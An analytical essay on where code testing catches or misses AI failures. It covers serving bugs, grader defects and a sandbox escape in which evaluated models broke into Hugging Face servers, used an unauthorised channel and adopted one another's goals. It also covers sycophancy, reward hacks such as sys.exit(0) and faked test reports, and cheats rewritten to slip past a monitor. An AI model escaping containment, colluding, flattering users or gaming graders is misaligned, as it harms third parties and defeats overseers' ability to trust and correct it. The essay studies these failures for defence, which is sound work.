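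Scanners vary a lot in quality. Sun and colleagues tested two existing tools for MCP servers, which had false positive rates of 24.6% to 43.1% and missed 63.8% to 73.1% of the vulnerabilities. Their own tool missed 7.7% and had no false positives. It reports a fault only after triggering it, so it was almost certain to do well on false positives. They also ran the comparison themselves, and the other tools might do better if someone else ran them.

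The 106 vulnerabilities amount to about one for every 376 repositories, but this rate is a poor measure of how safe the servers are. The scan covered only three kinds of fault, and only servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Many of the projects may have few users. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) classified over half of 8,401 such projects as low-value or abandoned. The rate gives a fault in an abandoned project the same weight as one in a popular server that could affect thousands of people.

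Scanning also can't show how people have set up a server. *Exposed by Design* (2026) points out that three of the largest static studies, including one of 67,057 registry entries, can't show whether a running server enforces its access controls. The code might contain a correct password check that the operator has switched off. Testers would have to connect to the running server to find out.

Researchers can also count vulnerabilities that have already been disclosed. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collected 53 of these, across 45 servers, from public security records and issue trackers. The scan by Sun and colleagues found twice as many undisclosed vulnerabilities, which suggests that public reports miss a large share of them.

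### Which bugs people report and fix

An issue tracker contains only the problems that someone noticed and reported. Suppose an agent crashes 100 times and silently deletes the wrong file 100 times. If users report half of the crashes and 5% of the deletions, the tracker will list 50 crashes and 5 deletions. Deletions would appear to be about 9% of the failures when they are half.

Silent failures account for 42% of the agent-reactive bugs but only 1.6% of the bugs that Islam and colleagues found on Stack Overflow. The two studies define silent failures differently, and agent-reactive bugs may be silent more often than others. The gap may also arise because people usually go to Stack Overflow with an error message they don't understand, and a silent failure doesn't produce one. Zhu and colleagues warn that private use of the software and the difficulty of diagnosing some failures may also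 hide severe problems from public trackers. Companies that don't publish their code or their trackers are mostly missing from these studies, which is why Chen and colleagues couldn't include Claude Code.

Studying only fixed bugs, as Zhang and colleagues did, also changes how common each cause appears. Ignored instructions caused 26% of all the agent-reactive bugs, but 18% of the 62 for which developers merged a harness fix. The share caused by false statements falls from 8% to 2%, while the share caused by unexpected tool values rises from 24% to 35%. Validation and unit tests handle bugs caused by unexpected tool values best, so a sample of fixed bugs makes agent software look more testable than it is.

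These counts don't measure how much harm a bug can do. The most discussed of the 255 agent-reactive bugs, with 81 comments, was a LangChain error that stopped the program when a model replied in ordinary conversation instead of the format the parser required. The totals give it the same weight as the Codex bug that overwrote a user's work and the Gemini CLI bug that could have run a command from a commit message. A team that prioritized its tests by the number of reports and comments would probably test the parser first.

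## Incident reports: which failures could a code test have caught?

Issue trackers list thousands of bugs, but they seldom record what the developers had checked before release. Companies' incident reports cover far fewer failures, but in much more detail. A good report gives the cause, the checks the faulty version had passed, and how someone noticed the problem, which is most of what a reader needs to judge whether a code test would have helped.

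### Good weights, faulty serving code

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults in the systems that run the models, not in the weights.

Starting on August 5, one fault sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among its servers raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Once a conversation reached the wrong server, it tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong server.

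Behavioral evaluation is a poor way to find a fault like this. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% of them correctly. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and the model fails every one, the score falls by about 0.6 points. Chance moves such a score by about 1.3 points if each run uses new questions. Anthropic's evaluations may also have bypassed the faulty router, since the company responded by promising to run them continuously on its live systems.

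The router broke an exact rule, that short requests should go to servers for short requests, so a code test doesn't need statistics. A programmer can send the router many kinds of request and check where each one goes. But Anthropic doesn't explain what singled out the 0.8%, and a handful of test requests might all have gone to the right place. An alarm on the long-input servers that goes off whenever a short request arrives would probably be safer, because it would check live traffic.

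Another fault began on August 25, when Anthropic installed a wrong configuration on some of its servers, and a feature meant to speed up the model started giving high probabilities to text that should almost never appear. Some people who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. That test has to run the model's real weights, but it checks the serving code. Its results are easy to judge because an English answer to an ordinary English question shouldn't contain Thai.

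### How a compiler fault could lose the best word

The remaining fault could exclude the most probable word. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the weights give every possible token a probability. The serving code collects the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, such as 99%, then picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. If the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the weights give "Paris" a probability of 97%, the model will nearly always write "Paris". But if the code loses "Paris" while collecting the candidates, it will pick a less probable token instead.

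The problem began with rounding. Claude's token probabilities are 16-bit numbers, which hold only two or three significant digits. Some of Anthropic's servers use Google's TPU chips, which work natively with 32-bit numbers. The compiler, a program that translates the serving code into instructions for the chip, saves time by converting some operations to 32 bits. Two operations that should find the same largest probability can then produce different results.

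A simplified example shows how that could lose a token. One operation finds that the largest probability is 0.4012 at 32 bits. The next keeps every token whose probability is at least that high, but it reads the probabilities at 16 bits, where 0.4012 becomes 0.4004. The code discards the top token because 0.4004 is below the 0.4012 cutoff.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. Its engineers added a workaround. In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the underlying rounding problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed.

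But the workaround had been hiding a deeper fault in the compiler. The serving code used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. Its mistakes were supposed to affect only the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), the method sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the top token could disappear again. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

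A simple test would run this code and an exact method of finding the top token on millions of random lists and compare the results, but the faulty code could easily have passed. It gave correct results on an ordinary processor, which is where programmers run many of their unit tests. On the TPU, its results changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and even with whether debugging tools were on. A useful test would have had to run all the token-selection code on the production chips, at the batch sizes in real use. Anthropic switched to the exact method, which is slightly less efficient, so the company no longer has to know every condition that triggers the fault.

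Before release, Anthropic normally relies on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and a trial with a small group of users. These missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model can write one odd word and still get the right answer. A capable model's scores can therefore stay high despite faults in the code around it, which is a reason to test the code directly.

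Users noticed the faults first, but their complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic did not investigate until late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent. The three faults overlapped and affected different models and servers, so the complaints contradicted each other. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read.

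### A bug that passed every review

A short test of a resumed session could have caught the Claude Code bug that kept clearing the model's earlier thinking. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, the bug went undetected in unit tests, end-to-end tests of the complete product, automated verification, reviews by several people and automated tools, and use by Anthropic's own staff.

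The change was meant to save money and time. When a user returns to a session after a break, the servers have dropped their stored copy of the conversation and have to process all of it again. To make this first request smaller, Anthropic decided that if a session had been idle for more than an hour, the harness would leave out the model's old thinking once, then go back to sending all of the thinking.

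Once a session passed one hour, every later request made the server keep only the latest block of thinking. If the user sent a message while the model was working on a job, the model lost even its thinking about that job. It kept editing files and running commands with less and less record of why. Dropping the earlier thinking also kept invalidating the stored copy of the conversation, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

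A loss like this could matter for safety. In the folder example, an agent might work out that a file with an uninformative name is the only copy of the user's budget and decide to keep it. If the harness drops that reasoning during the cleanup, the agent may later see the same name and delete the file. In its account, Anthropic mentions only forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, not harm of this kind.

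The checks failed for fairly ordinary reasons. The bug appeared only in sessions left idle for an hour, which a tester would have to think to try. It came from an interaction between the harness, the server's interface and the model's thinking feature, so each could work correctly alone. Two unrelated changes also made the bug harder to find. One was an internal-only experiment. The other changed how the product displayed thinking and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic tested the public version. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

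Afterward, Anthropic gave the faulty change to its automated code reviewer again. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had all the relevant code repositories, but missed it with the older Opus 4.6. This suggests that code review can catch such faults if the reviewer sees all the code involved. But this is only one bug, chosen because the engineers already knew about it, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the reviewer flags changes that are fine.

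So the bug was within reach of a code test, and the tests still missed it.

### Code and prompts that worked as intended

Code tests offer no protection if a program's makers wanted the wrong thing.

On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Some users had been waiting so long that the screen appeared frozen. In the company's evaluations, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic knowingly accepted the tradeoff. Users complained that the product felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. A unit test of the setting would not have caught the problem, because the default was medium, as intended.

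Tesla's "rolling stop" is a clearer case of coded behavior that affects safety. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037*, a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists seven conditions that had to be met before a car running Tesla's driver-assistance software could roll through an all-way stop. For example, the driver had to have enabled the feature, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour. No relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists could be nearby, and every road into the intersection had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

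The exact thresholds and on-off setting are signs that someone wrote the rule, although the system probably used neural networks to detect the pedestrians. Tests at 5.5 and 5.7 miles per hour would have shown the rule working, because the mistake was the decision to let a car roll through a stop sign at all. Tesla disabled the feature after meetings with the regulator.

Version 12 of Tesla's software later did much the same in Musk's demonstration. But that version had probably learned the behavior, so engineers had no named feature to switch off.

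The third change in Anthropic's April report was a two-sentence instruction in English, which the company added to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16. It limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. During its investigation, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see the effect of each, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company withdrew the instruction on April 20.

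The harm came from how the weights responded to the instruction, so behavioral evaluation was the right tool, but the first set of evaluations was too narrow. Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran in the second round. If it ran dozens, at least one score would likely drop by chance, though a drop in both models makes chance a less likely explanation.

From outside, all three changes looked like one vague decline. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping* describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from studying the code first toward editing it straight away. Her audit is good evidence that behavior had changed, but someone had to inspect the harness to tell how much of the change came from a setting, a bug or a sentence in the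 prompt.

### An update that learned to flatter

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the clearest published case of a failure in the weights. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI said this could be a safety concern because people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

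OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes to training and mentions no programming error. At one stage of training, several reward signals together score each of the model's responses, and OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its early assessment, OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

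Some invented numbers show how this can happen without a bug. A candid response scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the total, the candid response wins 0.78 to 0.69. If the two signals count equally, the flattering one wins 0.75 to 0.70. A unit test of the addition passes in both cases, and a code reviewer would see only an approved change in weighting.

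The update had gone through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release evaluations measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, people seemed to like the update. But that test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback OpenAI had just begun using as a reward in training. If users enjoy flattery, both the training and the test will favor it.

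Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. The company weighed their unease against the good numbers and released the update anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. The incident therefore involved a failure of human judgment as well as a failure in the model's weights.

The release finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in a model's personality. The comparison fits the repair particularly well, because keeping old versions and being able to restore them quickly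 is standard practice in conventional software. That practice worked here even though no code test could have found the fault.

A behavioral test for sycophancy isn't hard to design. A tester can describe the same weak business plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the model's assessment changes. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. These evaluations will help with this fault, but the next update may fail in another way that nobody is measuring yet.

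### Containment, and the models inside it

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating how well several of its models could attack software. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers.

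The containment was conventional software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company had tested and validated the sandbox in which it ran the models. But the models found previously unknown flaws in a supporting service that they could reach from inside the sandbox.

The weights contributed just as much. Nobody had told the models to leave the sandbox. Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. The agents looked for ways around the test instead of giving up, exchanged messages through a channel they weren't supposed to have, and adopted one another's goals. OpenAI found signs that training had rewarded some of this conduct. Some agents recognized that the activity was out of bounds and refused to join in, so the same training didn't produce the same conduct in every run. CyberScoop's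 *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's technical findings, gives the company's conclusion that alignment, the effort to make a model's goals match its developers' intentions, had failed as much as security had.

Better code testing might well have found the flaws that the models used first, but events earlier that month suggest that fixing them would have closed one route without removing the danger. In early July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the supporting service, OpenAI's security team blocked one known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. By July 8 the agents had found another way onto the internet. They later also used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, which OpenAI's tests would never have covered.

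Testers are at a disadvantage here because they have to find every usable flaw, while the models need to find only one. Suppose a system has five unknown flaws and testing has a 90% chance of finding each, independently. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one way out remains. Models that are good at finding flaws and can keep trying have a good chance of finding it.

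Changing the design can achieve more than testing the same design further. If the sandbox can reach fewer services, there is less code that could contain a flaw, and testers can examine it more thoroughly. OpenAI has since been building more isolated sandboxes, and network controls that should prevent a model from reaching the internet by breaking into a single service. It also plans to have its own models attack these boundaries continuously. These improvements to conventional code will limit a badly behaved model whatever the reason for its behavior.

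OpenAI had run the evaluations without many of the safeguards in its public products. In later tests with ChatGPT's normal harness and system prompt, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Because the harness is code and the system prompt is written instructions, it is unclear how much of the drop came from testable code. Even a hundredfold reduction may not be enough when many agents run at once. If the share of agents that would attack something falls from 10% to 0.1%, a group of 1,200 will still contain about one attacker on average, and in July the agents shared what they found.

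OpenAI's monitoring of the models' written reasoning wasn't running on these evaluations. The company believes its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, since OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behavior. It now requires such monitoring for its more capable models whenever they use tools in evaluations or in training by reward. Ordinary code can enforce this by preventing a run from starting without a monitor attached, and a unit test can check that it does.

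People also had chances to stop the incident early. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the unauthorized channel and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI to its own agents. More tests of code or models wouldn't have helped much with warnings that people had already received and set aside.

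### What the reports leave out

Few companies publish accounts as detailed as these, and they choose which failures to write about. Anthropic said in its 2025 report that it doesn't typically share this much technical detail. Users had already complained loudly about most of these failures, and Hugging Face had disclosed its break-in before OpenAI knew who was responsible. A company has less reason to write about a failure that nobody outside has noticed, so users may appear to discover a larger share of failures than they do.

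These cases also leave out testing's successes, because nobody writes a public report about a routing fault that a unit test stopped before release. Every failure here got past the developers' checks, so we can't tell from these cases how many others the same checks caught.

The developers wrote most of the accounts and had an interest in how readers would see the cause. Anthropic said in 2025 that it never lowers quality because of demand. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected, after the 2026 report, that Anthropic had trimmed idle sessions to cut costs and was using the delay for users as an excuse. Outsiders can't tell from the report whether this is true. Two independent research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July incident, but Forlini notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the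 agents, so readers can't judge how much the instructions contributed.

Anthropic's six cases concern the quality of answers, and its reports describe no injury, theft or lost data. The cases are evidence of how faults in code escape notice, but only indirect evidence about safety. Similar faults could do harm elsewhere. For example, in Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides whether to block a risky command. If a serving fault dropped the most probable token when that token was "block", the command might run.

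The table covers the eight failures in the two AI companies' reports. The last column is a judgment made with hindsight, which makes tests look easier to think of than they were.

| Failure | Cause | Checks passed | What revealed it | Could a code test have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers (2025) | Serving code | Benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks, small trial release | User complaints | Probably, with a check on live traffic |
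| Stray characters in Claude's answers (2025) | Serving configuration | The same | User complaints, then an investigation | Yes, if it ran the real weights |
| Claude's most probable token vanished (2025) | Compiler fault, exposed by a change in serving code | The same | User complaints, then an investigation | Perhaps, on the production chips |
| Claude Code had a lower default effort (2026) | Harness setting that worked as intended | Internal evaluations, which showed a small loss | User complaints | No |
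| Claude Code cleared earlier thinking every turn (2026) | Harness code | Human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, automated verification, staff use | User complaints, then an investigation | Yes, with an idle session and two turns |
| Claude Code's prompt limited answer length (2026) | Prompt text and the weights' response to it | Weeks of internal testing | Broader evaluations during an investigation of user complaints | No |
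| GPT-4o flattered users (2025) | Weights, through the choice of reward signals | Offline and safety evaluations, A/B test; some testers had doubts | User feedback and monitoring after release | No |
| OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face (2026) | Flaws in conventional software and the models' learned conduct | Testing and validation of the sandbox | Hugging Face's disclosure, then an OpenAI security alert | Only particular routes |

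## How defects in training code and graders become learned behavior

Claude's answers could recover as soon as Anthropic repaired its router and token selection, because faults in serving code don't change the model's weights. But training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, so if a bug in the training code makes the grader reward the wrong behavior, the model can learn that behavior and keep it after someone fixes the bug.

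### A grader that checks only for errors

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs that sort lists. The grader runs each program and then, in the same process, runs a series of checks, such as whether [3, 1, 2] comes out as [1, 2, 3]. A failed check stops the process with an error. When any process ends, it reports a number, which is 0 if nothing went wrong. The grader gives a reward of 1 if that number is 0 and no reward otherwise.

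The bug is that a program can end itself before the checks run. The Python command `sys.exit(0)` stops the process immediately with exit code 0, the code for success, so a program containing only this command earns the full reward.

Suppose that on a hard problem, 1 attempt in 1,000 is correct, 10 exit early and the rest fail. Training rewards correct solutions and early exits equally, so their probabilities grow by about the same factor and their ratio stays at 1 to 10. By the time failures have almost disappeared, about 91% of attempts exit early and 9% are correct. On an easy problem that the model already solves half the time, most attempts would end up correct instead. But because the same exit command works on every problem, while each problem needs its own solution, a model that learns to exit early on hard problems can start doing so on easy ones.

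An engineer who notices that the grader passes programs that exit early can make it count the completed checks. This fix changes a few lines of code but not the model's weights, so the model will keep writing programs that exit early. To change that behavior, the company has to restore an older version of the model or train it further with the repaired grader. Further training should work here, because 9% of attempts are still correct and can earn rewards. If the model never solved the problem, every attempt would score zero and there would be no correct attempts to reinforce.

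A unit test could have caught the bug before training began. The test would run the grader on four programs (one correct, one wrong, one empty and one that exits immediately) and check that only the correct one passes.

### A flipped sign

OpenAI researchers ran into a bug like this in an early experiment on training language models with human ratings. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they describe training a model to continue passages from books in a positive, happy way. People picked the best of several continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Its prediction, *r*, was the main part of the reward. The rest was a penalty for drifting away from the original model's writing:

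reward = *r* − β*K*

*K* measures the drift, and β sets how much it counts. Without the penalty, the model drifted into repetitive nonsense that scored well.

While reorganizing the code, the team introduced a bug that negated the whole reward formula and then flipped the sign of the penalty a second time. The model was in effect training on −*r* − β*K*, which still penalized drift, so it kept writing natural English while being trained toward the lowest possible rating. Without the second flip, the formula would have been −*r* + β*K*, which rewards drift and normally produces gibberish. The instructions had told people to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage was.

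The paper's formula for the ideal result of such training shows how strong the effect can be. Each continuation's final probability is proportional to its original probability times *e*^(*r*/β), where *r* is its rating. Suppose β is 0.5 and there are only two continuations, a cheerful one with a 99% chance and a rating of +2, and an explicit one with a 1% chance and a rating of −2. The explicit continuation's probability falls to about 3 in a million with the correct signs, but rises to about 97% with the flipped signs.

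The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the bug only after the run had finished. They suggest letting the people who rate the text halt training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the assembly line. A regression test could have caught the bug before the run started. Reorganizing code shouldn't change its results, so a test can score a few saved continuations before and after the change and check that the scores match.

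The system's design also made faults harder to isolate. It collected ratings, trained the rating model and trained the language model at the same time, so a bug in any of these steps broke the entire process. The team planned to run the steps separately in future, which would let engineers check each one on its own.

This bug was obvious once someone looked at the output, but the effects of a grader that is wrong on one task in twenty would be much harder to notice.

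### How often coding tests are wrong

SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding models, takes its problems from public Python projects. The model gets a bug description and must fix the code. Its fix counts as correct if it passes hidden tests taken from the project's own repair.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which experts had already screened. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of the 138. OpenAI had chosen problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower. If none of the other 362 had serious flaws, it would be about 16%.

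Most of the flawed tests were too strict. In 35.5% of the audited problems, they required specific implementation details. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description didn't mention, so a correct fix failed if it used another name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three faults.

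OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the 731 (27.4%) to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

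Both audits cover benchmarks, so they show how often tests like these are wrong, but not whether anyone trained a model on the faulty tests or whether companies' private training tasks are equally bad. Those tasks could be better, since companies can spend more on them, or worse, since training may need far more tasks than anyone can review by hand.

If a company did use such tests as rewards, the effect would depend on whether they were too strict or too loose. A test that is too strict doesn't reward a correct fix and favors a model that can guess a detail the description leaves out. OpenAI describes GPT-5.2 solving one problem whose tests required an option the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the project's release notes. A test that is too loose is worse for safety because it rewards unfinished work. In SWE-Bench Pro, the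 agents identified tests that checked too little in 4.1% of tasks, and this was the label the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of tasks.

A task can reward cheating even when its tests are correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. A unit test of the grader alone would miss this, but an integration test could check whether the model's working copy of the project contains the answer.

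### Reward code that read the reasoning

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the reward depends on that reasoning, training can teach the model to leave out anything that lowers its score, which makes the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Developers therefore try to hide the reasoning from the grader.

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). The error affected tasks involving graphical interfaces, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic is unsure how much the error changed the finished model's reasoning, but considers it plausible that it affected the model's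 ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its thoughts down.

An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of samples near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work. (CoT means chain of thought, the written reasoning.) It suggests reading 100 random examples of the exact input to the reward code. If 8% of all inputs contain reasoning, the chance that at least one of the 100 does is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. If only 0.01% do, the chance is about 1%. The person reading the examples must also know that the grader isn't supposed to see the reasoning, and Redwood thinks miscommunication about this may have been part of the problem.

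Redwood Research also proposes what amounts to a metamorphic test. A tester takes a finished attempt, changes only the reasoning and scores it again. If *R*(*x*, *c*, *y*) is the reward for task *x*, reasoning *c* and answer *y*, then for any other reasoning *c*′,

*R*(*x*, *c*, *y*) = *R*(*x*, *c*′, *y*)

If the grader is a language model, its scores may vary between runs, so the tester has to look for differences larger than that variation. The tester should also make changes that a grader would probably react to, such as adding a sentence admitting that the answer is a guess. Anthropic's larger error affected only certain groups of tasks, so running the test on every group could find it more reliably than reading a random sample.

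OpenAI found that it had made a similar mistake, accidentally grading the reasoning in some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking but not GPT-5.5. It found no clear sign that this made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, but it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Neither company appears to have had a test that reliably stopped this error before training, though the rule against grading reasoning is easy to state and check.

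### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that exits early writes useless programs, but the habit might also affect behavior unrelated to programming. Anthropic published an experiment on this in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes the experiment's design and their attempt to reproduce it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Reward hacking means earning a reward by cheating instead of doing the task as intended.

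Anthropic gave its models information about possible cheats, in the prompt or in invented documents, such as blog posts, added to their training text. It then trained them on coding tasks from its real training process. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

Golechha and colleagues had no access to Claude's weights or Anthropic's tasks, so they used four open models with 7 to 120 billion weights and a set of difficult programming problems. They deliberately left three faults in the grading, so a program could pass by calling `sys.exit(0)`, returning an object that compares equal to everything, or adding a file that changes the test report to "passed". In one version, the prompt described the cheats in plain English and asked the model not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat in most of the training settings. When documents were the models'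 only source of information about the cheats, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models did not. Switching to problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong model, solved only about 5% of the time made cheating more consistent, which fits the sorting example.

The spread to other misconduct was uneven. In one run of the smaller Olmo model, misconduct reached 65% in an evaluation about framing a colleague but stayed at 5.5% or less in three other evaluations. The researchers also repeated the training with the faults removed, as a control. The larger Olmo model misbehaved significantly more than its control after learning to cheat from documents. The result for the smaller model was less clear because its control had also become more prone to misconduct. Training on the documents increased misconduct in two models before any training by reward, so cheating can't explain all of the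 misconduct.

In a later, larger experiment at Anthropic, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments (training tasks with their tools and graders) that they knew a model could cheat. In a simulation based on the July break-in at Hugging Face, the model stole credentials and tried to fetch the answer key from Hugging Face and take over the grader. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack. But the trained model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misconduct would not earn a high reward, so ordinary alignment evaluations gave little warning.

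Comparing the model with its earlier version can't separate the effect of the flawed tasks from the effect of more reinforcement learning. A better comparison would be with a model trained for just as long on repaired tasks. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind recent cybersecurity incidents. In an assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic says that its pre-release audits gave it no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it has renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage misconduct.

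### Repairs before, during and after training

Removing the faults is the most direct remedy, and the British control runs give some evidence that it helps. Before training, Anthropic checks its environments for possible cheats and for prompts that don't match what the grader rewards. For Mythos Preview, it found and fixed many problems this way but missed others. It has not measured how effective the process is.

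Monitoring during training can catch some of what remains. In Anthropic's test on realistic examples, its monitor detected about 90% of the cheats often enough to rate them as severe. The monitor was unreliable when a model did only the part of a task that the grader would check, or stated a wrong answer confidently enough for a grader model to accept it. When Mythos Preview could rewrite a cheat up to 50 times and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the cheats fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic calls this test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models to evade the monitor.

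As a backup, Anthropic uses inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that a particular cheat is allowed. This is meant to keep a model that learns the cheat from also learning to break rules in general. Inoculation prompting can interfere with monitoring. In Anthropic's test, the monitor let one cheat through because the prompt had described it as allowed.

Once a behavior is in the weights, the remedy is usually more training. Early internal use of Mythos Preview showed worrying behavior, so Anthropic added training environments that penalize, among other things, destructive cleanup. Anthropic attributes the behavior mainly to gaps in what training covered, but thinks errors in how it built its environments may also have contributed. It had to judge the new environments by watching how later versions behaved.

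### Static analysis that looks at the data

Some faults in training code can't be detected without looking at the data. *Data-aware Static Analysis* (Meijer, Sandahl and Varró, 2026) gives the example of a five-line program that trains a support vector classifier, a model that judges how similar two cases are by the distance between them. If one column holds ages from 20 to 80 and another holds incomes from $20,000 to $200,000, a gap of $1,000 affects the distance far more than a gap of 40 years. The code runs without an error but trains a poor model. The same code is fine if the columns are already on similar scales.

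The tool traces the data back through the code from the training step to its source file. It loads a sample of that file and checks it against a contract, a written rule about what a function needs. One contract requires the columns to have similar scales. If the code rescales the data along the way, the tool calculates the effect without running the program.

In a trial on 21 randomly chosen data-science notebooks, the tool reported faults in 5. Seven of its 17 warnings depended on the data, and all seven came from the same notebook. Two of those seven were wrong. The tool had flagged a step for filling in missing values as unnecessary because its sample contained none, but the full dataset did have missing values.

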